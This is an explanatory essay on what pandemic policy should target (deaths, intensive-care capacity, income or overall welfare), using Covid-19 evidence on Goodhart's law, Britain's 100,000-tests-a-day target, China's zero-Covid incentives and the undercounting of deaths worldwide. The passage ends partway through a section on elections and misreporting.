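# What pandemic policy should optimise: deaths, hospital capacity, economic harm or overall welfare

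## What a pandemic policy can aim at

A pandemic is an epidemic of an infectious disease that spreads across many countries. Covid-19, caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, appeared late in 2019 and had reached at least 146 countries by the middle of March 2020. Governments had no vaccine, so most turned to restrictions, which are legal limits on contact between people, such as closures of schools and businesses. The strictest form is the lockdown, a general stay-at-home order. Restrictions slow the spread of infection, but they also reduce people's income, schooling and time with others. A government that imposes them therefore has to decide what it wants to achieve and how much it will give up to achieve it.

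In practice, governments base pandemic policy on what they can count, such as deaths, occupied intensive-care beds and national income. Each is a proxy for something people care about, and optimising one would often lead to a different policy than optimising another. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from Covid-19.

### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Infections rise while R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) distinguishes R from R0, its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune and nobody is taking precautions. R falls below R0 as people gain immunity or reduce their contacts.

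The speed of an epidemic depends on both R and the generation time, T, which is the time an infection takes to pass from one person to the next. HIV has an R0 of around 2 in some populations and influenza only about 1.3, but influenza spreads far faster because its generation time is days, while HIV's is months or years. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a daily rate of roughly r = (R0 − 1)/T and double every ln(2)/r days. In Britain, cases doubled every three to four days before the first lockdown. If infections double every 3.5 days, 100 become about 25,600 in four weeks. If they double every 5.5 days, 100 become about 3,400, so a two-day error in the doubling time can change a four-week forecast more than sevenfold.

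Left alone, an epidemic starts to decline when a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. With an R0 of 2.5 that is 60%, because 1.5 of the 2.5 people each case would have infected are already immune. Infections continue after that point, so the final total is higher. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) modelled an uncontrolled epidemic in Great Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the Imperial College London report that informed British policy in March 2020. They assumed an R0 of 2.4 and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal. They predicted that if nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die.

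### What restrictions do

Restrictions lower R by removing some of the contacts through which the virus spreads, but they also shift contacts to other settings. In their person-by-person simulation of the British population, Ferguson and colleagues assumed that closing schools and universities would raise contacts within students' households by half and contacts in the wider community by a quarter.

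Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Under mitigation, R stays above 1 and the epidemic continues with a lower peak until immunity ends it. Under suppression, the government pushes R below 1 so that cases fall. The best mitigation package they modelled isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from others. It halved deaths, to about 250,000, and cut peak demand for intensive care by two thirds, but that demand was still at least eight times higher than hospitals could meet, even with emergency beds. Suppression could keep demand within capacity, but few people would become immune, so the epidemic would return whenever the measures ended. They estimated that social distancing would have to be in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. They still recommended suppression. They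 did not consider ethics or economics, except to note that the social and economic harm would be enormous.

### Choosing before the evidence was in

Ministers had to choose a strategy while the estimates behind it were still changing. On 18 March 2020 Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, sent the Prime Minister a paper called *Protecting London*, extracts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. London had 800 intensive-care beds, and patients already filled more than 100 of them. If numbers doubled every five to six days, the rest would fill in 15 days. Yet the government's scientific advisers expected to need two to three weeks to learn whether the measures already in place were working. London may have had even less time. On 29 March the official *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020) put the doubling time before any measures at 3.3 days, and at that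 rate the three doublings from 100 beds to 800 would take ten days.

The delay arose partly because people reach hospital a week or more after they catch the virus, and partly because of poor measurement. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Britain tested so few people that the true number of cases on 13 March was several times higher than officials had thought. The virus's exact death rate was also uncertain. Ferguson and colleagues gave their 0.9% estimate an interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. The lockdown began on 23 March. Two days later the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, judged in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that a meaningful forecast was impossible, because its members could not yet tell how much people had changed their contacts.

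Waiting for better evidence also did harm. In *Core decision-making and political governance*, the main report of the Inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2025) treats putting off a decision as a decision not to act. The Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry had presented this modelling with too much certainty. Connah, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied for the Inquiry that the regulator had not challenged the Inquiry's conclusions on timing. The figure of 23,000 is therefore best treated as a model estimate, but because infections were growing exponentially, an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

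Hallett wanted lockdown kept as a last resort because it did too much social, economic and educational harm. She thought that contact tracing, self-isolation and face coverings might have made lockdown unnecessary if they had been introduced early.

### Goals, proxies, targets, constraints and triggers

Hallett also urged governments to settle their objectives as soon as possible in an emergency. By the Inquiry's account, the British government did not clearly do so in 2020. This is difficult because public debate tends to conflate several different things.

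A *goal* is something people want for its own sake, such as saving lives, which the British government included in its spring 2020 slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Officials cannot observe how many long and good lives a policy has preserved, but they can use the day's confirmed Covid deaths (deaths officially recorded as caused by or involving Covid-19) as a proxy. In *How a focus on wellbeing can help us make better policy decisions*, Dolan complained in 2021 that policymakers had made deaths, hospitalisations and cases their default measures.

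A *target* is a quantity that a government designs a policy to improve and uses to judge the result. According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, the British government designed its January 2021 lockdown to limit deaths, at a time when more than 1,000 people a day were dying of Covid-19. The death count was a proxy, because it stood in for something else, and this use made it a target too. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people act to control it, so using the death count as a target can make it a worse proxy.

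A *constraint* is a limit that a policy must respect while it pursues something else. Hospital capacity is the standard Covid example. *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models* (2025) treats infections as a target in one scenario and as a constraint in another. In the first, the planner minimises the total number of infections. In the second, "flattening the curve", the planner minimises the cost of intervention while keeping the number of people infected at any moment from exceeding a ceiling. The best policy in the second scenario is a single lockdown that tightens quickly as infections approach the ceiling and then gradually eases. Holding infections well below the ceiling has no benefit in this scenario, because the planner is minimising only the cost of intervention.

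A *trigger* is a level of some indicator at which restrictions start or end. Ferguson and colleagues simulated a rule under which general distancing and school closures began when hospitals diagnosed 100 new intensive-care cases in a week and stopped when the weekly figure fell to 50. They chose intensive-care cases because hospitals tested their sickest patients most completely.

Their simulations also show why a constraint cannot serve as a target. With an R0 of 2.4 and all the main measures combined, raising the starting trigger from 60 weekly cases to 400 increased peak demand from 1,200 beds to 4,900, still within the roughly 5,000 that Britain could provide in an emergency. A government that cared only about capacity would have been indifferent between the two rules. Over two years, however, the higher trigger raised deaths from 8,700 to 39,000 and reduced the share of time under distancing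 only from 78% to 71%.

### The candidates

Five quantities have had serious backing as something for policy to serve.

- Confirmed deaths: governments themselves were the main advocates, and the Inquiry defended the March 2020 lockdown on the ground that the loss of life without it would have been unacceptable.
- Years of life, which count how long each person who died could otherwise have expected to live: the Economics Observatory argued for these as a first step beyond counting deaths.
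- Hospital capacity: Ferguson and colleagues rejected mitigation chiefly because it would overwhelm intensive care.
- Income: Esmonde, Jones and colleagues, in *Lives versus livelihoods*, interviewed 38 people involved in pandemic policy in 17 American states, and the interviewees discussed protecting the economy as an objective distinct from controlling the virus.
- Overall welfare: Dolan wanted a single measure covering both the length of people's lives and how they experience them, and proposed the WELLBY, which in its usual form is one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person for one year.

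Modellers cannot leave such a choice vague, because they have to write it as a formula. In *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025), a planner sets the level of activity a(t), which equals 1 in normal times, to minimise

k(1 − S∞/N) + c₁∫(1 − a)dt + c₂∫(1 − a)²dt.

The first term is the cost of infection, k, times the share of the population that ever catches the disease (N is the population and S∞ the number who never catch it). The other two terms are the cost of lost activity, and the squared one makes deep cuts disproportionately costly. The basic version omits the extra harm when hospitals are full. *A Fokker-Planck Framework for Control of Epidemics* (2026) describes almost the opposite, a cost that is zero while infections stay below hospital capacity and very large above it. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive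 Control* (2026) puts the economy first, the capacity limit second and deaths below that limit third, an ordering the modellers chose as a deliberately harsh test. These formulas are all mathematically valid but express different preferences, and planners who start from different preferences can end up with very different policies.

### An invented country

The following example uses invented figures to compare the possible aims. A country of 10 million people has an average income of $40,000, so its national income is $400 billion a year. A pandemic arrives, and the government must choose one of three policies for the next twelve months. A poverty-year is one additional year that one person spends below a poverty line.

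| Invented outcomes over one year | Light restrictions | Moderate restrictions | Strict restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths | 30,000 | 18,000 | 5,000 |
| Years of life lost | 300,000 | 180,000 | 50,000 |
| Peak Covid demand, as share of intensive-care capacity | 180% | 95% | 30% |
| National income lost | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Added poverty-years | 200,000 | 350,000 | 750,000 |
| Weeks of school closure | 4 | 12 | 20 |

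If the government of the invented country minimises deaths, it chooses the strict policy, with 5,000 deaths. Minimising years of life lost leads to the same choice, because each death in the table means ten years lost under every policy. If the government wants the cheapest policy that keeps Covid patients within intensive-care capacity, it chooses the moderate one. The light policy would bring Covid patients to 180% of capacity. The moderate and strict policies both stay within it, but the moderate one costs $24 billion in lost income and the strict one $36 billion. If the government minimises lost income, it chooses the light policy, at $16 billion, and it would make the same choice if it looked only at poverty or schooling.

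Ranking by overall welfare requires deciding how many poverty-years, or weeks of lost schooling, count as much as a year of life. The table does not provide those weights.

In the invented country, every step towards strictness saves lives and reduces income, but economists doubt that strictness always reduces income in practice. Timing can also change this trade-off. The Inquiry found that Britain might have had a shorter lockdown, or none, if it had introduced its advisory measures sooner. In that case, the policy with fewer deaths would also have been the less disruptive one. The Inquiry also credited Scotland's quick local restrictions in autumn 2020 with avoiding a nationwide lockdown.

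How far two targets conflict can also depend on how easily the virus spreads. In the simulations in *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (2026), allocating vaccines to minimise infections can cause avoidable deaths, and allocating them to minimise deaths can allow extra infections. But when the virus spreads less easily, the infection-minimising plan keeps deaths close to the lowest achievable level. Choosing the death-minimising plan would then prevent few additional deaths and allow considerably more infections.

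## How choosing a measure as a target distorts it

Officials choose a proxy because it has moved with the goal in the past. But nobody was trying to change the proxy itself then, and the link can weaken once somebody does.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. Each bank picked the definition of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national spending, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people using it for control. In an account reprinted as Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018),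 he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a few observations and no deeper theory.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, formulated a similar law in the same decade, possibly earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant quote his version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves can raise that share by not recording the hard ones. The statistic is then wrong, and the victims of the unrecorded crimes get no investigation.

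The best-known wording of this problem, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

People now use the three interchangeably, but they are different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship and can hold even if nobody cheats. Campbell's treats distortion as a matter of degree and adds that the activity being measured suffers as well as the number. Strathern's is the broadest and least careful, since it implies that every target ruins its measure. That is too strong, because a target can make a measure somewhat worse and still be worth having.

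### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind these laws. The examples below use the invented country from the previous section, and their figures are also invented.

A proxy measures the goal with some error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for a large error. Suppose a government ranks its districts by how much each has cut infections, in order to copy the best. True cuts average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and measurement error averages zero with the same standard deviation. If the two are independent and normally distributed, a district that reports a 30% cut has on average achieved 25%, because half of its lead over the average is measurement error, though it is still a good district to copy.

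That reassurance depends on extreme errors being rare. Suppose five districts report cuts of 80% because they have lost most of their laboratory returns. They would top the ranking, although their true cuts are only average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case mathematically and finds that the law is weak when errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, however, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results.

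The relationship between a proxy and a goal may hold over the range people have observed but fail at extreme values. Suppose that as daily infections fall from 10,000 to 1,000, each reduction of 1,000 prevents five Covid deaths and causes no other deaths. To get from 1,000 to zero, the government has to seal off whole neighbourhoods. This prevents five more Covid deaths, but eight people die because urgent treatment reaches them too late. An official who had learned from the earlier range that fewer infections mean fewer deaths would still aim for zero, even though total deaths would rise.

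Raising a measure may not improve the outcome if the two move together only because a third factor causes both. Suppose one district runs 1,000 tests a day and has 10 deaths a month, while another runs 200 tests and has 30 deaths. The difference comes from the first district's large public health team, which tests widely and also traces the contacts of infected people. The government sends the second district 800 more tests a day. Both now run 1,000 tests, but the second still has 30 deaths because it has nobody to trace contacts. Manheim and Garrabrant add that an intervention can break a relationship even when the regulator understands it perfectly. Their example is a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and puts up so many that they change the wind.

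People with goals of their own may deliberately game a measure. Suppose the government dismisses any district chief who reports more than 50 infections in a week. In a district with 200 infected people, the usual testing would find 80 of them. The chief halves the number of tests, finds 40 and keeps the job, but undetected infections rise from 120 to 160.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critical reply to an early version of the scheme, questions whether all of this belongs under one name, because selection on noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair as history, since Goodhart was describing relationships that broke after banks began to use them. The distinction still matters for a government because the remedies differ. Better measurement reduces noise, but it does little about a district chief who controls how many people take a test.

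### 100,000 tests a day

Britain entered the pandemic with a working test but very few laboratories able to process it. On 12 March 2020 it stopped testing outside hospitals. On 18 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, promised 25,000 tests a day. On 2 April the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, set a target of 100,000 a day by the end of the month.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, he told MPs that the target was his decision and that the Prime Minister had agreed to it. The government's testing coordinator, John Newton, told MPs that it was not a target of SAGE, the scientific advisory group. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, later called it "an incredibly stupid thing to do".

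The testing target had no fixed definition. The Guardian's *Matt Hancock sets target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day* (2020) reported it as a target for England that would include antibody tests, which look for past infection, but the total Hancock eventually announced was for the whole United Kingdom. According to Full Fact's *Has the government really hit 100,000 tests a day* (2020), the government promised on its website to carry out 100,000 tests a day, while Downing Street promised on social media to test 100,000 people. These promises differ because some people need more than one test.

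On 1 May Hancock announced 122,347 tests for the previous day and said he had met the goal. Newton explained at the same briefing that the programme counted any test that left its control as soon as it was dispatched.

| UK tests counted for 30 April 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Kits posted to homes | 27,497 |
| Kits sent to satellite sites, such as hospitals | 12,872 |
| All other tests | 81,978 |
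| Total | 122,347 |

Not counting the kits the programme had sent out, the government missed its target by about 18,000 tests that day. The programme tested 73,191 people, about 27,000 fewer than the target number.

Whether this was gaming depends partly on when the counting rule changed. The Health Service Journal reported that the department's most senior official had approved changing the daily figure to include posted kits. According to PoliticsHome, Hancock said he did not recognise the claim. The government did disclose the split on the day, and stated on its website that the total included kits it had sent out. But the department had set the target, kept the count and announced the result. In Goodhart's own account, authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour to claim success.

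The number of kits posted was also a poor measure of how much testing was done. Chivers (2020), a science writer, reported on 6 May that care homes had used only 7% of the kits sent to them. Allan Wilson, president of the Institute of Biomedical Science, told Full Fact that many home kits would be void because people swabbing themselves often collect too little material. The department replied that the home test was reliable.

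The daily number of tests fell as soon as the deadline passed. Horti (2020) reported in *Daily coronavirus tests dips below 80,000, well short of government target* that it was below 80,000 by 4 May. The BBC reported in *Coronavirus: UK too slow to increase testing capacity, say MPs* that the government missed the target for eight consecutive days after first meeting it.

On 6 May the government announced an ambition of 200,000 tests a day by the end of the month. Five days later Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to ask Hancock to make clear whether the targets referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested (Norgrove, 2020). At the end of May Hancock announced that the country had reached 200,000, but he meant capacity, and the headline count of tests for that day was just over 115,000. City AM's *UK statistics watchdog hits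 out at government use of coronavirus testing data* quotes Norgrove's second letter, in which he objected that this count included kits posted out as well as tests carried out. He thought the government was aiming for "the largest possible number of tests", even if people understood the figures less well as a result.

### Did the target raise capacity?

The testing target can be defended as a way to galvanise the system, which Hancock told MPs was his aim. In the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* report of 2021, two committees of MPs judged it an appropriate way to force the rapid change that testing needed, but found it worrying that such a change had depended on one minister's initiative. Chris Hopson, who represented hospital leaders, told the BBC that the target had galvanised people, though he feared it had led to "testing for testing's sake".

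Even without the posted kits, the 30 April figure was an eightfold rise from the roughly 10,000 tests a day Britain was running when Hancock set the target. Much of the growth came late. The Independent put the daily total at around 20,000 little more than a week before the deadline, after which the government widened eligibility and opened more drive-through centres and mobile units. This late rush is what one would expect if the deadline was making people work harder.

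The target deserves less credit because testing capacity was already growing quickly. According to the health department's submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), capacity rose from 2,100 tests a day on 8 March to 10,949 on 27 March, doubling about every eight days. Tests completed in April doubled about every nine days. The comparison is rough, since one series is capacity and the other is tests done, and it is easier to double a small number than a large one. Still, these figures show no faster proportional growth in April than in March.

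The other reason comes from Hancock, who told MPs that 100,000 was not arbitrary because the department's internal projection for the end of April was already slightly above it. If that projection was sound, the target cannot have caused most of the increase, though it may have kept a fragile plan on schedule. *The case against policy targets*, from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, goes further and argues that capacity would have grown regardless because worldwide demand was drawing in supply. It offers no evidence for that either, and acknowledges that there is no counterfactual.

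The target seems likely to have increased effort modestly, which may have been worth the damage to the statistics. How useful that effort was depended on what was holding testing back. In early April that was the number of tests, so a target for tests addressed the right problem. By May the harder tasks were getting tests to the people who needed them and tracing the contacts of those who tested positive. The epidemiologist Keith Neal told Full Fact that without contact tracing, testing everyone would only show how many people had the virus. Britain did not resume widespread community testing until 18 May.

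### Counting cases in China

China's central government set a far more demanding target, under a policy it called "dynamic zero-Covid" from 2021. Local governments had to find each outbreak early and stop it completely, so local officials' careers depended on the number of infections. On 24 December 2021, a day after the city of Xi'an locked down its 13 million residents, the Communist Party's discipline commission announced that it had punished 26 officials there for failing to control the outbreak. In March 2022, Jilin province dismissed the mayor of Jilin city during another outbreak.

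The target kept China's recorded infections very low through 2020 and 2021, which almost certainly prevented a great many deaths before vaccines were available. The harm came from what officials could neglect without adding to the case count. On 1 January 2022 staff at a Xi'an hospital kept a woman who was eight months pregnant waiting outside because her negative test had expired a few hours earlier, and she lost the baby. Hospitals risked closure and blame if they admitted an infected patient, but turning a patient away added no cases. The city's health director apologised publicly and the authorities suspended the hospital's manager, but only after the story had caused national anger.

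Shanghai locked down its 25 million residents in stages from 28 March 2022 and did not reopen until 1 June. Many people ran short of food within days. In early April a deputy mayor said the city had enough rice and meat in stock but had trouble delivering it, because the lockdown had also confined the couriers. A nurse with asthma died after her own hospital could not treat her because it had closed its emergency department for disinfection.

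Shanghai's authorities also relied on a narrower measure, the number of infections found outside quarantine. On 17 May they announced that it had reached zero in all 16 districts, while the city was still recording hundreds of new infections a day. The measure made sense because people already in isolation are unlikely to infect the public. But officials could also lower the number by quarantining more people before they tested positive, and residents complained that neighbours of infected people had to go into quarantine even when their own tests were negative.

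Some of this would have happened under a strict lockdown with any target, because it is hard to feed 25 million people at home. The case target added a strong incentive to prevent the next infection and a weak one to prevent anything else. The extreme-values mechanism fits this case best. Against the earlier variants, short local closures could bring infections to zero. The Omicron variant spread so much faster that reaching zero required closing whole cities for weeks, which made preventing each further infection far more disruptive than before.

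Under a case target, officials also get no credit for making infections less deadly. In March 2022 only about half of Chinese people over 80 had received two vaccine doses. This was partly because early official guidance had put younger adults first and many older people distrusted the vaccines, but local officials whose jobs depended on case numbers also had little to gain from persuading them.

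### Keeping an indicator useful

The responsiveness that makes an indicator excellent for monitoring can also make it a poor target. Case counts respond quickly to changes in the epidemic, but also to changes in testing. When nobody gains from a low count, analysts can often estimate how much testing has changed and correct for it. Once careers depend on the count, the people who decide how much to test have a reason to lower it by testing less, and the correction becomes much harder.

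Norgrove also argued in his second letter that testing statistics should help people understand the epidemic and help managers run the testing programme. He thought the government's statistics served neither purpose well. PoliticsHome's *Statistics watchdog blasts Matt Hancock over inadequate figures on coronavirus testing* also quotes the letter.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists ways to protect a measure, the simplest of which is to use several. Different measures tend to call for different behaviour, so they are harder to game together. A government that had reported tests completed, people tested, time to a result and the share of contacts reached would have gained little by posting test kits. Chivers thought a set like this could have driven the increase in testing nearly as well. However, with several numbers available, a minister can quote whichever looks best.

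Independent audit deals with that if it comes early enough. Norgrove's first letter arrived eleven days after the deadline, when the argument over posted kits was already public. Manheim recommends imagining in advance how people could game a measure. Anyone who had done this on 2 April might have asked whether a posted kit counted as a test.

It also helps if the people judged by a measure do not collect the data for it. In late April 2020 the Office for National Statistics began testing a random sample of households, with or without symptoms. Local officials could not lower the survey's estimate of infections by testing fewer people.

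Rotating the indicators that count makes it less worthwhile to game any one of them. Manheim discusses similar methods, such as random weights, secret measures and measures chosen after the event. All of these have drawbacks for a government, because people want to know the rules by which officials will judge them, and secrecy makes a measure look unfair even when it is not. Manheim therefore holds public authorities to a higher standard of fairness than private firms.

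He also suggests using a measure to set a minimum standard instead of a quantity to maximise. This reduces the pressure on the measure, but the remaining pressure is concentrated around the threshold, as with the invented district chief who had only to stay below 50 reported infections.

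## Counting deaths: confirmed deaths, excess deaths and misreporting

Death counts look harder to distort than infection counts. An official can lower a case count by testing less, but rich countries register almost every death. Officials can still dispute the cause, and countries used different rules to decide whether Covid-19 had killed someone.

### How a death comes to count as a Covid death

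Some countries accepted a death as Covid-related only if the person had tested positive. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) note in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* that this leads to undercounting wherever tests are scarce. Other countries counted only hospital deaths, which left out people who died in care homes or at home. Belgium, by contrast, counted care-home residents whom doctors suspected of having Covid-19 even without a test, which helps explain why its recorded death rate in spring 2020 was among the highest in the world.

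Several countries counted only deaths within a set period after a positive test, often three or four weeks. Such a limit leaves out a patient who dies of Covid-related organ failure in the sixth week, but still includes one who was already dying of cancer and happened to test positive. England had no limit at first, so a person who tested positive in April, recovered and died in a road accident in July was counted. On 12 August 2020 the government introduced a 28-day limit, which reduced the United Kingdom's official toll from 46,706 to 41,329.

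The Office for National Statistics kept a separate weekly count for England and Wales, based on death certificates. Seghezzo et al. (2024), in *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response*, describe the long argument over whether to count people who died "with" Covid-19 or only those who died "from" it. A certificate can separate the two in principle, but it depends on a doctor's judgement. University College London researchers linked the health records of 57 million people in England and found 15,486 deaths within 28 days of a Covid diagnosis where Covid-19 was not listed as a cause, according to HDR UK's *Most comprehensive analysis of COVID-19 data reveals previously unattributed deaths* (2022). Some of these people probably died of Covid-19 and some did not. Not every case can be settled, because nobody can observe whether the patient would have died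 without the infection.

Changing the rules for counting Covid deaths can greatly change a country's toll. Peru had relied mainly on positive tests. In 2021 it audited its deaths, accepted other evidence such as symptoms and scans, and raised its toll from about 69,000 to more than 180,000. ISRAEL21c's *New report exposes which countries under-report Covid deaths* describes this revision.

### Excess deaths and the choice of baseline

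Analysts can avoid the question of cause by counting every death. They take the number of people who died in a period and subtract the baseline, which is the number they would have expected without the pandemic:

excess deaths = observed deaths − baseline.

*Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak) introduced the World Mortality Dataset because nobody was collecting and regularly updating figures on deaths from all causes for the whole world.

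The baseline is an estimate, and analysts can reasonably choose different ones. Suppose the invented country recorded 90,000, 91,000, 92,000, 93,000 and 94,000 deaths in the five years before its pandemic, because its population was ageing. If that trend had continued, 95,000 people would have died in the pandemic year. An analyst who uses the five-year average would expect only 92,000. Suppose also that the pandemic does not change the number of deaths from causes other than Covid-19, so that 113,000 people die in total under the moderate policy and 100,000 under the strict one.

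| Invented baseline | Expected deaths | Excess deaths, moderate policy | Excess deaths, strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued trend | 95,000 | 18,000 | 5,000 |
| Average of last three years | 93,000 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Average of last five years | 92,000 | 21,000 | 8,000 |

The strict policy has 13,000 fewer deaths than the moderate one whichever baseline the analyst picks, because the baseline cancels out when both policies apply to the same country and year. The baseline does matter when comparing excess deaths with the official toll, or one country with another. With the five-year average, a government that reported all 5,000 of its Covid deaths under the strict policy would seem to have hidden another 3,000. The error grows each year because expected deaths keep rising while the average stays at 92,000, and over three years it would total 12,000 deaths.

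Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overloaded or because they were afraid to go to one. But Neumayer and Plümper point out that influenza was almost absent in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22, which lowered excess deaths. Excess deaths can therefore be higher or lower than official Covid deaths. In 2020, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count*, Russia's excess deaths were 6.25 times its official Covid toll, while France's were 15% below its toll.

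The method also needs reliable records from before the pandemic. If a country has 100,000 deaths a year and the share it registers rises from 60% to 66%, it will seem to have 6,000 excess deaths even though the number of deaths has not changed. Karlinsky (2022), in *International Completeness of Death Registration 2015-2019*, compiled the number of registered deaths in 181 countries so that researchers can estimate what share each country misses.

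### How many people died

In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Governments had reported 5.4 million. A WHO official quoted in the BMJ blamed the undercount on a lack of testing and death certification, and said that 70 countries do not issue cause-of-death certificates.

Two months earlier, a study in *The Lancet* had estimated 18.2 million excess deaths. CIDRAP's *Global COVID-19 deaths may be 3 times higher than recorded* reports that the researchers, at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, had weekly or monthly death records for 74 countries and 266 states and provinces, and had to estimate the rest with a model. The WHO also relied on models where records were missing. Its uncertainty range was 13.3 to 16.6 million, and the Lancet study's was 17.1 to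 19.6 million. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one group was too confident. Both estimates are still around three times the official toll. Think Global Health attributes most of the excess to uncounted Covid deaths, though the share varies by place.

The WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths over the two years, nearly a third of its global total. India's official toll at the end of 2021 was 481,080, about a tenth as many. Oman Observer's *Covid death toll far exceeds reported by countries* reported that the WHO's data had been ready since January 2022, but India's objections to the method had delayed their release.

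India reported about 149,000 Covid deaths for 2020. In 2024, Gupta, Hathi and colleagues used a national household survey to estimate that there were about 1.19 million excess deaths in 2020, eight times as many. The Delta wave in spring 2021 was worse, so an assessment of India's policy at the end of 2020 would have missed most of its deaths, even with an accurate count.

The gap also exists in countries that register nearly all deaths, but it is much smaller. In the United States, the early official toll may have undercounted Covid deaths by 19%, according to a 2026 estimate in *Science Advances*. This appears to be the estimate covered in CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%*.

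### Weak records or manipulation

A large gap between excess and reported deaths can result from poor record-keeping as well as deliberate manipulation. Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, tried to separate the two in 134 countries and territories. They collected death figures by hand from before and during the pandemic, including some that local journalists had obtained through freedom of information laws. They estimated 12.47 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, compared with the 5.08 million Covid deaths that governments had reported.

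They concluded that 45% to 55% of governments misreported the number of deaths, generally by understating it. Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* reports that 62 countries under-reported, leaving out an average of 14.5% of "expected covid deaths". The 14.5% is probably a share of the deaths expected from all causes, because the two totals imply that governments missed nearly 60% of Covid deaths.

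Karlinsky and Shayo adjusted for countries' capacity to diagnose and report deaths, including medical diagnostics, access to hospitals and staffing. Most of the misreporting remained after the adjustment, so capacity alone did not explain it. Misreporting was greater where institutions placed fewer limits on the executive, in countries with a communist legacy and in countries that held elections during the period. It was smaller where the public was more "sophisticated", measured by education and internet access.

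Karlinsky and Shayo infer manipulation by ruling out other explanations, so anything their capacity measures miss can look like manipulation. They acknowledge that some countries may have recorded a Covid death only when they were certain of the cause, without meaning to hide anything. An inherited habit of strict certification might explain part of the communist-legacy result, but it is harder to see why doctors would be more cautious wherever the executive faces fewer limits. The study makes widespread manipulation likely but does not prove that any particular government manipulated its count. Its estimates are also not wholly independent of the WHO's, since Karlinsky joined the organisation's mortality assessment group in March 2021, according to WSWS's *Interview with Ariel Karlinsky, the creator of the World Mortality Dataset* (2022).

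Neumayer and Plümper had already found that the average gap between excess and official deaths was larger in autocracies than in democracies. Autocracies seemed to have done better in the pandemic on official figures, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used excess deaths. They controlled for factors that can change the gap without deliberate misreporting, such as the number of infections, the age of the population, national income and the effectiveness of government.

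They were wary of Benford's law, a popular test for invented numbers based on the pattern that about 30% of the figures in many natural datasets begin with the digit 1. The test needs figures that span a very wide range. Belarus, for example, never reported more than 11 Covid deaths a day before 18 August 2021, so an odd pattern of first digits in its figures would be weak evidence that they were invented.

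Neumayer and Plümper argue that every government wants to appear successful, but autocrats have more power over health authorities and the press. They add that a government does not have to fabricate data, because a very narrow definition of a Covid death has the same effect. Excess deaths can reveal this undercounting only if the government publishes its total number of deaths, which Turkey stopped doing.

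### Elections, careers and nursing homes

Karlinsky and Shayo found more misreporting in countries that voted during the pandemic, but *Elections and (mis)reporting of COVID-19 mortality* (Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov, 2024), a University of Freiburg discussion paper, found less in countries with a presidential election coming up. It covered only 2020 and compared 24 countries that were due to elect a president in the following two years with 70 that were not. Nobody had timed the elections with a pandemic in mind, so the comparison resembles a natural experiment.

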